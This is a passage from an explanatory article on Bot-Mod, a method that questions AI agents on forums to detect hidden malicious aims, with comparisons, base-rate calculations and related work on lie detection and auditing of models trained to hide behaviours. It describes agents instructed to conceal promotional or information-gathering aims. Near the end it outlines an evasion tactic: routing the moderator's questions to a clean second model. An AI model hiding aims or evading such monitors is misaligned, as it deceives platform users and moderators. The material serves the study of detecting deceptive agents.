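| Spam | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

The results add up to 0.952, so the software divides each by that number. The total for the four hidden aims has risen from 0.40 to 0.60.

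If the questioning ended here, Bot-Mod would flag Dana as malicious, because the probabilities of the hidden aims add up to 0.60 and it flags an agent whenever that total reaches one half. It would label her with the most probable hidden aim, narrative pushing. The label is less reliable than the flag, because organic contribution is still more probable than any single hidden aim. The three aims that Dana said nothing about in her answer contribute 0.26 of the 0.60, so several weak suspicions could also get an honest agent flagged.

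### When the questions stop

The moderator stops after three questions, or earlier if the probability of either organic contribution or the four hidden aims combined reaches 0.98. For Dana, the hidden aims have a combined probability of 0.60, so the moderator continues. If her next two answers got the same scores as the first, that probability would rise to 0.80 and then 0.92, still short of 0.98 when the questions ran out.

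This happened with most of the agents Al-Lawati and colleagues tested. In communities like those used for calibration, only 21% of cases reached 0.98 within three questions. Bot-Mod correctly separated malicious from harmless agents in 93% of those cases and 77% of the rest.

A stopping threshold of 0.90 reduced the average number of questions from 2.85 to 1.81. This made almost no difference to the decision about whether an agent was malicious, but the labels for specific aims became less accurate. At the stricter threshold, each case took about 18 runs of the moderator's model.

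### The test agents

Nobody knows the real instructions of the agents on Moltbook, so the researchers had GPT-5 write hidden instructions for invented personas, each suited to a particular community. A promoter in m/crypto, for example, had to advertise outside wallets without appearing to.

Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, played every persona. Each wrote a post of its own and a comment on a real Moltbook post. This produced 1,890 test items from the seven communities that the researchers also used for calibration, and 2,196 from six new communities, including those for art, politics and travel.

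Each persona appears six times, so these totals make the test look larger than it was. The items from familiar communities came from 315 personas, only 29 of which pushed a narrative. Results for individual aims are therefore quite uncertain.

### The competing methods

Al-Lawati and colleagues compared Bot-Mod with five methods that use only the text of the post or comment. In the simplest, the moderator's model labels the text directly. In three others, the same model reasons step by step before labelling, criticises and revises its first label, or produces eleven labels from which the majority is taken. The fifth method uses BERT, an older and smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples.

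They also tested AgentXposed, which questions the agent and has a language model judge its answers. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Who's the Mole?* to find a saboteur among agents working on a shared task. The judge first rates the agent's apparent personality from 1 to 10 on six traits, including honesty and humility. AgentXposed then asks questions based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, and the judge rates the agent again after each answer. In the comparison with Bot-Mod, AgentXposed flagged an agent if the ratings moved by more than one point on average.

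The last comparison method in the table is a version of Bot-Mod that asks the same three questions but has a judge read the answers. "Familiar" refers to the communities used for calibration.

| Method | Composite F1, familiar | Composite F1, new | Malicious agents caught, familiar | Harmless agents flagged, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label from the text | 0.601 | 0.600 | 49.8% | 5.5% |
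| Majority of eleven labels | 0.602 | 0.600 | 49.7% | 5.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.508 | 0.541 | 42.4% | 6.1% |
| Label, criticism and revision | 0.426 | 0.392 | 50.3% | 18.5% |
| BERT | 0.591 | 0.519 | 54.7% | 9.6% |
| AgentXposed | 0.500 | 0.492 | 47.3% | 23.9% |
| Bot-Mod's questions with a judge | 0.655 | 0.661 | 63.9% | 14.0% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 67.2% | 9.1% |

The composite score combines two F1 scores. The first measures how well the method separates malicious from harmless agents, and the second measures how well it names the aim of the malicious agents it has caught. The composite is the product of the first score raised to the power 0.7 and the second raised to the power 0.3, so the first counts for more.

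AgentXposed did better in its designers' own experiments. In one setting it caught 77.5% of saboteurs who kept arguing for an inferior solution, and 84% of its flags were right. But in those experiments it could follow an agent through a whole team discussion, whereas here it started from one post or comment. An honest agent may also sound different when questioned about its motives, which could explain why the method flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless agents.

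### What the questions add

Bot-Mod's first estimate, before any questions, scored 0.610 in familiar communities, and questioning raised the score by 0.126. The gain was about twice as large for comments as for posts, probably because comments were less than half as long, so the first estimate was based on less text.

Al-Lawati and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from asking the questions rather than from how Bot-Mod scores the answers. Their figures support this only for new communities. In familiar ones, having a judge read the answers raised the score from 0.610 to 0.655, and Bot-Mod's own scoring raised it further, to 0.736. In new communities, the judge and Bot-Mod's scoring did about equally well overall, but the judge flagged more than twice as many harmless agents (15.4% compared with 7.0%).

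The choice of questions also affected the score. With random questions, the score in familiar communities was only 0.637. Leaving out either the question about process or the confident claim lowered the score by about 0.05, but leaving out the request for checkable details barely changed it.

Nobody checked the details, which may explain this last result. Bot-Mod measures how natural an answer would be for each aim, so a false list of threads can score as well as a true one. A human moderator could look up the threads Dana names and might learn more from them than from the wording of her answer.

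The researchers also tested Bot-Mod, without recalibrating it, on SE-VSim's simulated LinkedIn chats, where some agents try to extract information. It scored an F1 of 0.867 for separating malicious from harmless agents, compared with 0.795 for AgentXposed. Two-thirds of the chats in the dataset are malicious, so if the test kept that proportion, a detector that flagged every agent would score 0.80, which makes Bot-Mod's result less impressive.

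In a simple evasion test, telling malicious agents to act harmless when questioned slightly raised the share that Bot-Mod caught, from 67.2% to 70.6% in familiar communities.

### Which aims it recognises

Bot-Mod identifies covert promotion more reliably than any other hidden aim. Its most common mistake is to classify a malicious agent as organic, especially if the agent is pushing a narrative or trying to get information, since those agents stay on topic.

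The method correctly labelled only 30% of spam agents as spam in familiar communities and 21% in new ones. It usually mistook the rest for organic participants or promoters. AgentXposed and the competing methods that read only the text each labelled at most 7% correctly. They flagged about half of the spam agents as malicious but misidentified their aim.

If the moderator only wants to remove the account, getting the agent's aim wrong matters less than missing the agent. It matters more when the moderator has to decide what else to do. If Dana has been collecting passwords, the people she spoke to need a warning, but if she has been posting links to phone cases, deleting the posts is probably enough.

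### Ten thousand agents

In familiar communities, about 43% of the test items came from malicious agents, and 85% of Bot-Mod's flags were correct. Malicious agents are probably much rarer on most platforms.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 are malicious, and Bot-Mod performs as it did in familiar communities. It would catch 67.2% of the malicious agents, or 672. It would also flag 9.1% of the 9,000 harmless ones, or 819, so only 45% of the agents it flagged would be malicious.

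Srivastav and colleagues use the general formula for this calculation:

**Precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))**

If 1% of agents were malicious instead of 10%, Bot-Mod would flag 67 malicious agents and 901 harmless ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

Questioning still has an advantage over reading posts alone. On the platform with 1,000 malicious agents, the simplest label from the text would correctly flag about 500 of them and wrongly flag about 500 harmless agents. Al-Lawati and colleagues also calculated Bot-Mod's performance with a threshold strict enough to flag the same share of harmless agents. At that threshold, it would catch about 600 malicious agents.

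Bot-Mod flagged 3.6% of harmless posts and 14.6% of harmless comments, which averages to 9.1% because the test had equal numbers of each. Moltbook has nearly five comments for every post, and with that mix Bot-Mod would flag almost 13% of harmless items.

Choosing a moderator model by its composite score can lead to many more false alarms. When Mistral-7B replaced Qwen3-8B, Bot-Mod's composite score rose slightly, to 0.738 in familiar communities and 0.712 in new ones. But it flagged 34.7% of harmless agents in the familiar communities, which would mean about 3,100 false alarms on the imagined platform.

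With Qwen3-8B as the moderator, checking all 1,491 flags at two minutes each would take a person about 50 hours. That could be worthwhile on a platform with 672 malicious agents, but much less so on one with only 67.

### Larger models and aims learned in training

All the test agents ran on small models and had their aims written in their instructions. It is unclear whether Bot-Mod would work as well on stronger models or on agents that learned an aim in training.

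Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied the related problem of detecting when a model says something it believes to be false in *Did you lie?*. When they told 31 models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is somewhat encouraging for Bot-Mod, although three of the detectors relied on information from inside the model, which a platform wouldn't have.

The results were much worse for 13 versions of two models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. For one detector, the researchers put 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model and measured how strongly it leaned toward each answer. The detector's accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. Training may not be the only reason for the drop, because this detector also did badly when the researchers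 used instructions instead of training to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender.

The fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect model's private reasoning, still reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Dana's platform couldn't use this detector because it can't see her reasoning.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used questioning to look for a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. Another AI agent questioned each model through ordinary chat and guessed its behaviour up to ten times. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

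The investigator's task was harder than Bot-Mod's in one way, because it had to describe the behaviour instead of choosing from five aims. But it could change the suspect model's instructions during the test, which a forum moderator can't do. These results are most relevant when the operator can retrain the model, as with the groups that built political agents from modified Chinese models. An operator who only writes instructions for a commercial model is closer to the case Bot-Mod was built for.

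### Agents and people who don't answer

The invented personas make a cleaner test than real accounts would. Each had one aim from a fixed list and clear instructions to hide it. A real operator might give Dana two aims, write vague instructions or change them halfway through a campaign.

An operator could also send the moderator's questions to a second model that has Dana's persona and posting history but no hidden instructions. That model would answer like an organic participant, so Bot-Mod would have little to rely on except its first estimate from the post. The evasion test didn't cover this tactic, because the agents in it still had their hidden instructions. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave stronger opponents to future work.

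The method would be even harder to use on a forum for people. A real beekeeper might ignore the questions, or take offence when a moderator claims that she is serving an outside goal. Treating silence as suspicious would penalise members who are busy or private, but accepting it would let Dana's operator evade the questions by telling her not to reply.

Nobody has measured how often Bot-Mod would flag people who do reply. Its training answers all came from language models, but a person might write only "what? I just like bees". That answer could be unusual under all five aims, so small differences between the scores might be very weak evidence of the person's aim.

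A forum could avoid questioning people by using Bot-Mod only on accounts it already knows are automated. This might help with an openly labelled account like Brightwell Backup's, whose hidden aim is to collect sales information. It wouldn't help with Dana unless the forum had first found out she is an AI.
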